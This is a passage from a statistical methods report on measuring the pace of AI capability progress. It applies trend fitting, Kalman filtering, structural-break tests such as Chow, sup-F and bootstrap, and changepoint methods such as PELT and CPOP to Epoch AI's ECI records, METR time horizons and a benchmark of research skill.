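| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.22 | 56 | 7.5 | 11 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.55 | 28 | 30.4 | 21 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.71 | 49 | 23.6 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.48 | 47 | 6.0 | 13 |

The twelve velocities range from 1.7 to 55.5 points a year, but each differs from the fitted line's slope of 14.2 by no more than 1.5 times its own standard error. The highest comes from a gain of 2.4 points in 16 days between two models whose 90% intervals from Epoch AI overlap (142.6 to 147.3 and 145.3 to 148.5).

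When the thirteen dates are measured in years, their squared distances from the mean date add up to 3.39, so the standard error of the fitted slope is 1.16/√3.39, or 0.63 points a year. With so few models, a 95% interval extends 2.2 standard errors each way, from 12.8 to 15.6. The velocity from the first record to the last, 14.9, has a larger standard error, 0.94, because it ignores the eleven models in between.

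Averaging the twelve neighbour velocities gives 19.1, about a third too high, because a plain average gives a 16-day gap as much weight as a 104-day one. Weighting each velocity by the length of its gap cancels the middle readings and gives 14.9 again.

A trend can easily seem to change when it is estimated over shorter windows. Lines fitted to five consecutive records have slopes ranging from 9.7 (April to November 2025) to 18.9 (November 2025 to April 2026). This near-doubling is weak evidence of a change in trend, because the difference of 9.2 has a standard error of 4.8 and these are the two most extreme of nine possible windows. A proper test is needed to determine whether the thirteen records contain a break.

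### Local regression and a drifting velocity

A fixed window gives each reading full weight until the day it drops out. Local regression avoids this by fitting a separate line around each date of interest, with weights that fall gradually to zero at a chosen distance, called the bandwidth. A common weight is (1 − (d/h)³)³, where d is the distance from the date and h is the bandwidth.

With a bandwidth of one year, the method estimates the velocity of the thirteen-record series at 13.3 points a year in August 2025, with a standard error of 0.9. At the last record, in June 2026, the estimate is 17.7 points a year, with a standard error of 1.9. The error roughly doubles because the final date has readings on only one side. The latest velocity is therefore the least certain, even though it matters most for detecting an acceleration. A narrower bandwidth would respond faster to changes but make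 the estimates noisier.

A state-space model treats level and velocity as hidden quantities. Between readings, the level changes by velocity × Δt plus a small random shift, and the velocity changes by a separate random amount. Each reading is the level plus measurement error. The Kalman filter forecasts the next reading, then uses the forecast error to correct its estimates of both hidden quantities.

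For example, suppose the current estimates are a level of 155 with a standard error of 1 and a velocity of 14 a year with a standard error of 4, and the two errors are uncorrelated. The forecast for three months later is 155 + 14/4 = 158.5. If we ignore drift over this step, the forecast level has variance 1² + (4/4)² = 2, and its covariance with the velocity is 16/4 = 4. If a reading has an error variance of 2, the difference between the reading and the forecast has variance 2 + 2 = 4. The filter therefore adds 2/4 of that difference to the forecast level and 4/4 of it to the velocity, in points per year. A reading of 161.5 is 3 points above the forecast, so the new estimates are a level of 160 and a velocity of 17 a year. The standard error of the velocity falls from 4 to about 3.5.

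The assumed amount of drift controls the smoothing. With no drift, the model reproduces a straight least-squares line. If the drift is large compared with the measurement error, the estimated velocity follows the latest differences. An evaluator can use the data to choose the amount, but should show the result for several values because thirteen readings provide little information about it. The model improves on a fixed line by widening the error bar on the velocity during a long gap between readings.

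### What keeping only records does

Every velocity in the table of thirteen models must be positive because the series includes only models that set a new record, so a period without one adds no points. By 1 September 2026, 84 days after Claude Fable 5, no model in Epoch AI's data had passed it. Claude Opus 5 came closest in July, at 161.6, while the fitted line had reached 165.2. Adding the unchanged record of 162.5 as a fourteenth reading on 1 September lowers the slope from 14.2 to 13.6 points a year. Fitting the best reasoning model released in each quarter, whether or not it set a record, gives 13.7. The selection rule therefore changes the slope by about half a point a year, roughly one standard error.

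Selection also biases the frontier upward, because when several models are about equally good, the one with the most favourable error sets the record. With independent errors of standard deviation 1, the best score from two equal models is 0.56 too high on average, and the best from ten is 1.54 too high. A constant bias would raise the whole line without changing its slope. But if the number of models competing for the record grew from two to ten over two years, the frontier would rise by about half a point a year even if the models did not improve.

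The nominal error bar is probably too small as well. A model whose score is underestimated tends to miss the record and drop out of the sample, so the remaining points scatter less than they should. The errors are also not independent, because some records come from closely related models, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, and all thirteen scores come from one joint fit.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) describes a related problem with release schedules. A laboratory with a much stronger model could release it once or split the gain into 100 small upgrades. On an axis that only ranks models, the 100 upgrades look like an unprecedented burst of progress. On the ECI, both routes end at the same level, so the slope would change much less. The usual formula would still treat the upgrades as 100 independent observations and give a very small error.

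Epoch AI deals with part of this by refitting the trend in 500 versions of the index, each computed from resampled data. Its 90% prediction interval for a record on 9 June 2026 runs from 158.9 to 166.9. The textbook formula, applied to the thirteen central scores, gives a narrower interval of 159.6 to 164.3. Resampling captures the uncertainty in the scores, but it doesn't account for how the series would have differed if developers had released different models.

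### Velocity as a doubling time

When a quantity grows exponentially, its velocity in units per year keeps changing, so a doubling time is more useful. If a time horizon H doubles every d months, log₂H rises linearly by 12/d per year. H grows 3.3-fold a year with a doubling time of 7 months, 8-fold with 4 months, and 10-fold with 3.6 months. All the estimators above work on log₂H. The error bar is best calculated for the slope, and its ends then converted to doubling times. For example, a slope of 3.3 ± 0.5 doublings per year gives a doubling time between 3.2 and 4.3 months.

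*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon. It found that an exponential fitted the horizons of models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which is why METR reports a doubling time. The first estimate of that doubling time was 7 months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR noted even then that the pace might have risen in 2024 to a doubling every 3 to 5 months, but only six data points supported this.

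In January 2026 METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Most of the new horizons fell within the old confidence intervals, yet the estimated trend became much faster, and *METR Time Horizons* put growth at ten times a year. Small changes to individual readings can noticeably shift a trend when they go in opposite directions at the two ends of the series.

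A doubling time estimated from two neighbouring time horizons is unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. That is 1.26 doublings, or one every 2.0 months. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours, so even if the earlier figure were exact, the doubling time could be anywhere from three weeks to two and a half years.

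### METR's November 2026 update

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that models had nearly saturated the enlarged task set by then. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues extends it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes new tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, and more open-ended work. Citing The Information, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months and that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

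Both accounts give a doubling time of four months for the earlier plot. The updated doubling time of 3.6 months is a tenth shorter and is equivalent to tenfold growth per year. The update therefore supports continued fast exponential growth much better than it supports a further speed-up during 2026.

The doubling time seems fairly robust to errors in the human task times. METR usually takes the average time of successful human attempts as a task's length and treats it as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation that allowed for errors in these times. The horizons themselves changed much more. Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between people shifted them by a factor of 2.3 in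 either direction.

The difference arises because multiplying every task time by the same factor shifts the whole line on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope, while an error that grows with task length does change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test for one such error, which would arise if METR had timed stronger experts on the harder tasks. For example, if the times were right for one-hour tasks but a typical expert would need 32 hours for tasks listed at 16, a rise from 1 to 16 hours would really be five doublings instead of four. A reported doubling time of 3.6 months would then be 2.9 months.

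Estimated doubling times also depend on how task difficulty rises with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A model series whose horizons were passing through the 2-to-30-minute range would show very short doubling times even if the models were improving at a constant rate.

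Strong models are hard to measure partly because they fail so few tasks. If a model still succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the task length at which its success curve crosses 50% lies beyond the data. For example, a test might include ten 16-hour tasks, with a curve on which the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles.

| Successes on ten 16-hour tasks | Estimated 50% time horizon |
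|---|---|
| 6 | 26 hours |
| 7 | 43 hours |
| 8 | 79 hours |

Two more successes triple the estimate, which equals almost six months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months. Adding longer tasks brings the crossing point back within the range of the data, but they are expensive to time. Having three experts do one 40-hour task means paying for 120 hours of work. As Cotra notes, METR's earlier set had far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and more of the long tasks' human times were estimates.

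Velocity is also hard to estimate for open-ended work, because no program can score it. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The first result gives some indication of the models' current level, but we can't estimate velocity from it because the series is still at its floor.

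Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the pace of progress on benchmark tasks is a poor guide to the pace at work. Using ECI scores, he estimates that the frontier had an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September. That is 133 times the horizon of about 12 minutes derived from OpenAI's internal use, and 177 times the figure for Google. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The 26.7-hour estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates well past 16 hours, the limit up to which METR trusted its older tasks. The slower growth is a more serious challenge to the benchmark trend, since a constant gap between benchmark and workplace tasks would have left the doubling time the same, but four months is a short period for estimating a slope.

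### Why "accelerating" needs a named scale

If 5 ECI points still correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, then at 14.2 points a year the horizon should double every 4.2 months, reasonably close to METR's 3.6. GPT-5 has an ECI of 150 and a time horizon of about 2.3 hours. Starting from there, steady progress on the index looks like this:

| Months after GPT-5 | ECI | Gain in points | Time horizon | Gain in hours |
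|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | | 2.3 hours | |
| 4.2 | 155 | 5 | 4.6 hours | 2.3 |
| 8.5 | 160 | 5 | 9.1 hours | 4.6 |
| 12.7 | 165 | 5 | 18.3 hours | 9.1 |

Progress is constant when measured in ECI points or in doublings of the time horizon, but accelerating when measured in hours. If the horizon instead grew by two hours a year, from 2 to 4 to 6, progress would be constant in hours but slowing in doublings. The conversion between ECI and time horizon is only approximate for individual models. Claude Opus 4.5 has almost the same ECI as GPT-5, 149.97, but about twice the time horizon.

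Let C(t) be the level on one scale and f(C) the level on another, where f always increases. The velocity on the second scale is f′(C)·C′, which has the same sign as C′, so models that are getting better on one scale are also getting better on the other. The acceleration on the second scale is f′(C)·C″ + f″(C)·(C′)². If progress is steady on the first scale, C″ is zero, and any acceleration on the second comes entirely from the curvature of f, which depends on the choice of scale.

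Lewis points out that if hours of time horizon measured capability directly, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (about 5 hours) to Opus 4.6 (about 12 hours) would, oddly, be a larger advance than everything before it. On the ECI the same step is 5 points, about four months of progress at the average rate. Lewis also suspects that the acceleration both scales showed in 2024 may come from a measurement problem they share.

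A true kink is less sensitive to the choice of vertical scale, because a smooth change of scale leaves the ratio of the slopes before and after it unchanged, as does a change of clock. A gradual speed-up can disappear when the scale changes, so anyone who reports one should name the scale and explain why equal steps on it mean equal progress.

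## Testing a finished series for a break

The fitted velocity of the ECI frontier ranged from 9.7 to 18.9 points a year across five-record windows. To test whether a difference like that is a break or ordinary scatter, an analyst fits the whole series once with a single straight line and once with two. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the analyst checks whether the improvement is larger than noise alone would produce.

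### A date fixed in advance

If the analyst has a date in mind before seeing the scores, the usual tool is the Chow test, named after the economist Gregory Chow. Fit one line to all n readings and call its sum of squared residuals S₁. Then fit one line to the readings up to the date and another to the rest, and call the sum for both together S₂. The test statistic is

F = [(S₁ − S₂) / k] / [S₂ / (n − 2k)],

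where k is the number of coefficients in each line, here 2 (a level and a slope). The top is the improvement per extra coefficient. The bottom is the noise variance, estimated from the two-line fit. Without a break, F usually comes out somewhere around 1.

Splitting Epoch AI's thirteen records after the seventh gives these fits:

| Fit | Records | Velocity (points a year) | Squared residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
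| One line | 13 | 14.2 | 14.71 |
| o1-mini to GPT-5 Pro | 7 | 12.7 | 8.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro to Claude Fable 5 | 6 | 17.4 | 2.44 |

F = [(14.71 − 10.46) / 2] / (10.46 / 9), or 1.83. With thirteen readings and no break, F exceeds 1.83 in 22% of cases and 4.26, the 5% critical value, in 5%. A gap this large between the two fits is therefore quite ordinary, even though the slope ratio of 1.37 looks like a respectable acceleration.

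This does not show that progress was steady. The difference between the two velocities is 4.7 points a year, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 10.5. At this split, the later velocity would have had to reach about 18.5 points a year for the difference to be distinguishable from noise, so a test on thirteen records could easily miss a real acceleration of 30% or 40%.

The critical value assumes that the errors are normally distributed, have the same variance on both sides of the date, and are independent of one another. Neighbouring AI scores often violate the last assumption. If the variance changes along the series, *Structural Breaks* (Hansen, 2012) recommends the related Wald test, which can estimate the variance separately on each side.

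A break date counts as fixed in advance only if it was chosen for a reason outside the scores, such as the launch of the first reasoning models or a change of test software. Someone who notices a bend in the chart around October 2025 and computes a single F statistic for that date has already searched for the break by eye.

### Searching for the date

Usually nobody knows the date, and the analyst tries them all. On the ECI records, eight splits leave at least three records on each side:

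| Last record before the split | Velocity before | Velocity after | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.5 | 14.6 | 0.10 |
| o3 | 15.6 | 15.8 | 1.80 |
| o3-pro | 14.4 | 16.7 | 1.85 |
| GPT-5 | 14.0 | 18.3 | 3.79 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 12.7 | 17.4 | 1.83 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.6 | 16.7 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 13.1 | 18.6 | 1.60 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 13.1 | 15.0 | 2.17 |

In a series without a break, F at one date has a 5% chance of exceeding 4.26. The largest of eight F values exceeds 4.26 in well over 5% of such series, because any of the eight can pass the threshold.

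The remedy is to compare the largest F, called sup-F, with the values it takes in series without a break. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003) tabulates the critical values for long series. For two coefficients and a search that excludes 15% of the readings at each end, sup-F exceeds 5.00 in 10% of series without a break, 5.86 in 5% and 7.78 in 1%. (The paper gives these on the Wald scale, where they are twice as large for two coefficients.) The 5% critical value for a long series is only 3.00 when the date is fixed in advance, so using 3.00 after a search gives a false-alarm rate far above 10%.

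The ECI records contain no detectable break. Their sup-F is 3.79, which is below the critical value of 4.26 for a single date fixed in advance, and searching over dates can only make the critical value higher.

For short series, Andrews's values are often too low. They also rest on the assumption that the explanatory variables are stationary, meaning that they behave the same way throughout the series, and a calendar date obviously does not, because it only goes up. A bootstrap avoids both problems by building the critical value from the analyst's own dates and noise:

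1. List the admissible dates. Hansen suggests leaving out 15% of the readings at each end. A short series also needs at least three readings on each side, because a line passes exactly through any two.
2. Compute F at every admissible date and keep the largest.
3. Fit a single line to the real series. Make an artificial series by adding to each point on that line a residual drawn at random from the real ones. This series has the right dates and roughly the right noise, and no break.
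4. Run the whole search on the artificial series and keep its largest F.
5. Repeat this a few thousand times. The p-value is the share of artificial series whose largest F is at least as large as the real one.

Step 4 is the one that people get wrong. If the analyst computes F on the artificial series only at the date with the largest F in the real data, the calculation leaves out the search over dates and the p-value is again too small.

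The correction can change whether a test finds a break. Hansen tests a seven-coefficient model of US economic growth from 1960 to 2011 and gets a largest Wald statistic of 27. Andrews's approximation gives a p-value of 0.008, but a bootstrap like the one above, drawing new normal errors instead of reusing residuals, gives 0.106. Hansen concludes that the tabulated test rejects far too often in small samples. *Testing Parameter Stability* (O'Reilly and Whelan, 2005) traces the test's poor performance to explanatory variables that drift slowly and to noise whose size varies, and reports that a version of the bootstrap designed for such noise works well.

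No version of the search can find a break among the last few readings. On the ECI records, the latest split the search allows comes after February 2026, so it would miss a change that began with GPT-5.5 Pro in April. Hansen describes another test by Andrews for this case, which compares the misfit of the last few readings with the misfit of every other stretch of the same length.

### TasteVal, a break that survives the search

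Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, ran this kind of test on designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them, a skill that matters for automating AI research. Their benchmark has eight machine-learning research problems. The model under test describes each experiment in words, and a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100, an Nvidia AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same rules, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the baseline.

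They scored the same runs in two ways. The compute multiplier compares how much computing the expert and the model need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model 20, the multiplier is 2. The performance multiplier measures only the final score, on a scale where a naive solution gets 0 and the expert gets 1.

Jaffe and Sherburn fitted the trend to seventeen models, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 5.5, that were at the frontier when released. Both multipliers should grow by percentages, so they fitted straight lines to the multipliers' logarithms. They looked for a break at every release date that left at least three models on each side, and repeated the search on 3,000 artificial series without a break.

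| | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Largest F | 26.5 | 7.2 |
| Where it falls | 11 December 2025 | 11 December 2025 |
| Bootstrap p-value | below 0.001 | 0.12 |
| Doubling time | 14.0 months before, 3.0 after | 14.6 months throughout |
| 95% interval | 6.6 to 54 before, 1.7 to 5.0 after | 8.4 to 29.8 |

GPT-5.2 was released on 11 December. A single line leaves 18% of the variation in the compute multiplier unexplained, and two lines leave 4%. The slope ratio is 14.0 / 3.0, or about 4.7. This change is much larger than any in the ECI records, so seventeen models are enough to show it.

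The performance multiplier shows how much searching for a break date affects the result. For seventeen readings and a date fixed in advance, the 5% critical value is 3.81, and an F of 7.2 would have a p-value of about 0.008. It would also pass Andrews's 5.86. But when the artificial series go through the same search, 12% of them have an F at least that large. Jaffe and Sherburn would have reported a second break if they had used either of the easier standards.

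The break in the compute multiplier also remained when they dropped models, changed how they compared weak models with strong ones, or replaced the two separate lines with one bent line. The median doubling time after the break stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months. At least 91% of resampled datasets still showed a break in every variant except the one that left out the two newest models. There the share fell to 82%, so a fair part of the evidence comes from the end of the series.

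The rate before the break is much less certain than the rate after it, because only six of the seventeen models came out before GPT-5.2, spread over two and a half years. The interval for the earlier doubling time is therefore wide, from 6.6 to 54 months. This makes the estimate that progress became 4.7 times as fast less reliable than the estimate that the multiplier has recently doubled about every three months.

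### How well the data fix the date

A search always returns a best date, even when several others are nearly as good. To see how far the best date stands out, Hansen recommends plotting the two-line sum of squares against the candidate date. A sharp V suggests a strong break, while a flat or ragged curve suggests a weak one or none. For the ECI records, the sums run 14.4, 10.5, 10.4, 8.0, 10.5, 10.3, 10.8 and 9.9. Only the 8.0 is clearly lower than the rest, which lie between 9.9 and 10.8 apart from the first.

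Jaffe and Sherburn calculated an interval for the break date using a different bootstrap from the one behind their p-value. They resampled the eight tasks with replacement, then resampled runs within each task, recomputed every model's multiplier and searched for the break again, repeating this 1,000 times. The break fell at GPT-5.2, on 11 December 2025, in 48% of the resamples. It fell at GPT-5.4, in March 2026, in another 20%, and at Claude Opus 4.7 or Opus 4.5 in most of the rest. It is therefore fairer to date the break to between late November 2025 and April 2026 than to 11 December, and it would be a mistake to look for its cause in some special feature of GPT-5.2.

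Uncertainty about the break date adds uncertainty to the velocities. When the researchers held the date at 11 December in every draw, the interval for the later doubling time narrowed from 1.7–5.0 months to 2.3–4.8 months. An analyst who finds a date by searching and then treats it as known will likewise report too narrow an interval.

For a simple jump in level, the 95% interval extends about 11 × (σ/δ)² readings to either side of the estimated date, where σ is the noise and δ is the size of the jump, according to Hansen's account of a result by the econometrician Jushan Bai. That is about 3 readings each way if the jump is twice the noise, and 11 if the two are equal. The length of the series does not appear in the formula, because readings far from the break add little information about its location. Less noise per reading, or more readings close to the break, would date it more precisely.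 An evaluator who still has the checkpoints from that part of a training run can test them to get more readings.

Eo and Morley (2015) cite several studies that found a problem with Bai's intervals, and Hansen reports the complaint that the intervals miss the true date too often when the break is small or moderate. An alternative method tests each possible date and keeps those that the data do not rule out. In the US growth example, Bai's 90% interval runs from 1979 to 1982. The alternative runs from 1981 to 2011, the end of the data, and leaves out the best estimate, late 1980. Hansen is unsure whether such intervals are too wide. When the two methods disagree this much, it is safer not to base an explanation on the date.

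### Why the two multipliers disagree

The performance and compute multipliers come from the same models, tasks and runs but give different results, probably largely because of how the two scales relate to each other.

Research results tend to improve quickly at first and slowly later. Suppose, hypothetically, that an expert reaches a score of 0.35 after 2.5 hours, 0.7 after 5 hours, 0.8 after 10, 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40. Now take five models that use all 40 hours and end at exactly those scores:

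| Performance multiplier | Expert's hours to that score | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 2.5 | 0.06 |
| 0.70 | 5 | 0.13 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 20 | 0.50 |
| 1.00 | 40 | 1.00 |

At the bottom of the score range, doubling the final score doubles the compute multiplier, but near the expert's level a gain of 11% to 14% is enough. Models whose final scores rose at a constant percentage rate would therefore seem to speed up sharply on the compute scale as they approached the expert's level.

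The published multipliers follow this pattern. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the compute multiplier rose about 4-fold and the performance multiplier 2.4-fold. They rose 7-fold and 1.9-fold from GPT-5 to Opus 4.8, and 2.7-fold and 1.1-fold from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5. Individual readings are uncertain (the interval for Opus 5.5 on the compute scale is 1.15 to 4.37), but the gap between the two multipliers widens at each step.

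If this is the main reason, the compute multiplier may have curved upwards gradually and never broken. Vera-Valdés (2026) proves in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* that a break test applied to a long, smoothly accelerating series will reject a single line and return a break date even though no break occurred. The p-value below 0.001 therefore rules out steady exponential growth of the compute multiplier, but not a gradual upward curve.

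Some evidence also supports a real change around the end of 2025. The search on the performance multiplier peaked at the same date, and a p-value of 0.12 with seventeen models is weak evidence against a break. Jaffe and Sherburn also replaced release dates with ECI scores to test whether faster general progress explained the change. The break stayed at GPT-5.2, with a largest F of 14.5 and p = 0.003. The compute multiplier doubled every 15.7 ECI points before the break and every 4.6 after it, a slope ratio of 3.4, compared with 4.7 against release dates. Faster general progress thus accounts for only a small part of the change. However, this check does not settle the question of scale, because it also uses the compute multiplier.

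Which multiplier to use depends on the purpose. A forecaster who wants to know how far AI could stretch a laboratory's supply of chips needs the compute multiplier, and its recent growth matters whether it came from a break or a curve. If models' judgement about experiments itself began to improve faster in December 2025, the change should also appear in the quality of the final results, but so far it does not clearly appear there.

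### A cut-off on the slope ratio

Ho and colleagues used a different method on the scale that became the ECI. They searched for the best break date, found April 2024, and then checked whether the slope after it was at least twice the slope before. The slope was 0.352 units a year on their scale before the break and 0.689 after, or roughly 8 and 16 ECI points a year. The ratio of 1.95 was just below the cut-off. They note that it is close to the 1.75 implied by a change in METR's doubling time from 7 months to 4.

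A cut-off like this ensures that a reported acceleration is large enough to matter, which an F-test on a very long series would not. But it does not account for noise. In the reasoning-model series, velocity in the fastest five-record window is also 1.95 times that in the slowest, even though the series contains no detectable break. It is better to require both a ratio large enough to matter and a sup-F that noise would rarely produce.

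### More than one break

A long series may change several times. The simplest way to find the changes is binary segmentation, which looks for one break, splits the series there, and searches each part again until it finds no more. It can fail when two changes cancel. Suppose a score is 10 for eight checkpoints, 12 for the next four, and 10 for another eight. Ignoring noise, the best single break lowers the sum of squares by only 2.1, while two breaks together lower it by 12.8. If each break must lower the sum by at least 5, binary segmentation stops at the first step and misses both.

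The Bai–Perron procedure can search for all the breaks jointly. For each number of breaks, it finds the dates that give the smallest total sum of squares. Trying every combination would soon become impossible, but the fit of each segment does not depend on the others, so a program can compute each segment once and combine the results. The number of fits then grows with the square of the series length, however many breaks there are. The analyst tests whether the series has any break and can then test each segment for another. For this sequential version, Hansen also describes re-estimating the first date after finding the second, because the first estimate came from a model that left out the second break.

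Penalised segmentation replaces the sequence of tests with a price. The program looks for the segmentation that minimises

total misfit + β × number of breaks,

where β is the penalty for each break. Here are twelve invented readings with a noise variance of 1: 10, 11, 9, 10, 12, 13, 11, 12, 20, 21, 19, 20. Each segment has a constant level, and the misfit is the sum of squares around it.

| Breaks | Smallest misfit | Total with β = 5 | Total with β = 10 |
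|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 230 | 230 | 230 |
| 1 | 14 | 19 | 24 |
| 2 | 6 | 16 | 26 |
| 3 | 5 | 20 | 35 |

With a penalty of β = 5, the program reports two breaks, after the fourth and eighth readings. With β = 10, it reports only the one after the eighth, and with β = 0.9, it reports five, most of them in the noise. The program detects the large jump from 12 to 20 at any penalty up to 216, but misses the small step from 10 to 12 once the penalty passes 8.

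*Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley, 2011) introduced PELT, a fast way to find the exact minimum. PELT builds on an older recursion that moves along the series and stores, for each reading s, the lowest total for the series up to s. To find that total, the recursion takes each candidate t for the latest break before s, adds together the stored value for t, the misfit from t + 1 to s, and β, and keeps the lowest sum.

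PELT adds a step that discards candidates for the latest break once they can no longer beat the others. In the example with β = 5, the best total up to the fourth reading is 2. When the ninth reading, 20, arrives, a segment from the fifth reading to the ninth has a misfit of 53, so putting the latest break after the fourth reading gives a total of 55 before adding the penalty. The best total up to the ninth reading is 14. Whatever readings come later, putting the latest break after the ninth will be at least as good as putting it after the fourth, so the program permanently drops the fourth. When breaks keep occurring as the series grows, the expected running time rises only in proportion to the series' length.

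This speed doesn't matter for thirteen records, where a program can try every possible set of breaks, but it helps with training logs of many thousands of steps. In simulations, Killick and colleagues found that binary segmentation was even faster than PELT but substantially less accurate.

Two standard choices for β are AIC, which sets it to 2p, and BIC, which sets it to p × ln(n), where p is the number of parameters that each break adds. Neither is designed to give a chosen false-alarm rate. On the thirteen ECI records, a break adds a level, a slope and a date, so the BIC penalty is 3 × ln(13), or 7.69. If misfit is measured as n × ln(S/n), where S is the sum of squares, the best split lowers the misfit by 7.95. This is more than the penalty, so BIC accepts a break, although the sup-F test finds nothing unusual in the same series.

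The safest way to set β is to simulate series without a break, on the same dates and with the same noise, and raise the penalty until the method finds a break in only 5% of them. Varying β also shows how much the result depends on it. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) describes an extension of PELT that solves the problem for a whole range of penalties, and *Efficient penalty search for multiple changepoint problems* (2014) is about that search. A break that persists over a wide range of penalties, like the jump from 12 to 20, is more credible than one that appears only in a narrow range.

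### Jumps, kinks and staircases

The results of every method so far depend on what kind of change it allows at a break. PELT is often set up to fit constant levels separated by jumps. On a rising series, that setting reports breaks that don't exist. With β = 5, it divides the readings 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 12, which lie on a straight line, into four levels separated by three breaks. Before running such a program on a capability trend, an analyst has to set it to fit a line to each segment.

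The Chow test fits two separate lines, which can differ both in slope and in level where they meet, so a jump, a change in slope or a mixture of the two can raise F. In the table of eight splits, the velocities on either side of o3 are almost identical, at 15.6 and 15.8, so nearly all of that split's F of 1.80 comes from a difference in level. For the split with the highest F, after GPT-5, the earlier line is at 152.6 on the date of GPT-5 Pro and the later one is at 150.9. A frontier of record scores cannot drop by 1.7 points, so this "break" partly reflects GPT-5 Pro's unusually small gain.

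If only a change of velocity makes sense, the analyst can force the lines to meet. *The kinematics of global warming* (2026) gives the usual formula, leaving aside its terms for other influences on the climate:

y = a + b·t + c·max(t − τ, 0).

The slope is b before the date τ and b + c after it. The paper tries every monthly date that leaves at least 60 readings on each side and keeps the one with the smallest sum of squares. On the ECI records, with τ at GPT-5 Pro, the velocity rises from 12.5 to 17.0 points a year. The sum of squares is 10.51, compared with 10.46 for separate lines, so allowing a jump at that date barely improves the fit. The kink adds only one coefficient, and F is 3.99, below the critical value of 4.96 for a fixed date. Moving the kink back to GPT-5, the best date for separate lines, lowers F to 1.6.

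Several kinks at once are harder to find than several jumps. *Detecting changes in slope with an L₀ penalty* (Maidstone, Fearnhead and Letchford, 2017) reports that simple binary segmentation does not work for kinks, and neither do the fast methods for jumps in their usual form. Those methods treat each segment separately, but when lines must meet, the end of one segment fixes the start of the next. The paper's program, CPOP, therefore tracks both the date of each possible break and the fitted value there, as *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) explains. CPOP adds a fixed penalty for each change of slope, whatever its size.

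Some alternatives penalize each change in slope in proportion to its size. One kink of 6 points a year then gets the same total penalty as three kinks of 2, so the penalty does little to favor a single date. Maidstone and colleagues found this approach less reliable at locating breaks. The software described in *cpop* (2022) lets the user choose the grid of dates at which the slope may change, so an analyst working with release dates can allow kinks between models as well as at them.

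The choice between a jump and a kink should depend on what could have caused the break. A new test version or a new kind of model can shift the level suddenly, and forcing the lines to meet would make that shift look like a change in velocity. A gradual increase in spending on training would change the slope but not the level, so allowing a jump would only add a coefficient and weaken the test. If both are plausible, fitting both and reporting the velocities from each helps. Jaffe and Sherburn did this, and their doubling time after the break moved only from 2.7 to 2.5 months in the median draw.

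## Telling a break from a smooth curve

A large sup-F rules out a single straight line, but a series can depart from a straight line without having a break. The readings 0.5, 2, 4.5, 8, 12.5, 18, 24.5 and 32 follow the formula t²/2, with no noise and no break. A single line leaves a residual sum of squares of 42, while two lines, split after the fourth reading, leave only 2. F is therefore 40, well above the 5% critical value of 6.94 for a break date fixed in advance. An exponential, or the first half of an S-curve, can also produce a large F without a break.

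The analyst therefore has to compare a broken trend with smooth curves as well as with a line. Information criteria such as AIC and BIC do this on the readings already in hand, by charging each shape for its coefficients. The other method is to fit each shape to the earlier readings and see how well it predicts the later ones. If the series above continues, the forecasts from its first eight readings are:

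| Clock | Actual level | Forecast from one line | Forecast from two lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 40.5 | 33.0 | 38.0 |
| 10 | 50.0 | 37.5 | 44.5 |
| 12 | 72.0 | 46.5 | 57.5 |

A quadratic would get all three right. If readings had a typical error of 3 points, the ninth reading would hardly distinguish the quadratic from the two lines, but the twelfth easily would.

### Four shapes for the same seventeen records

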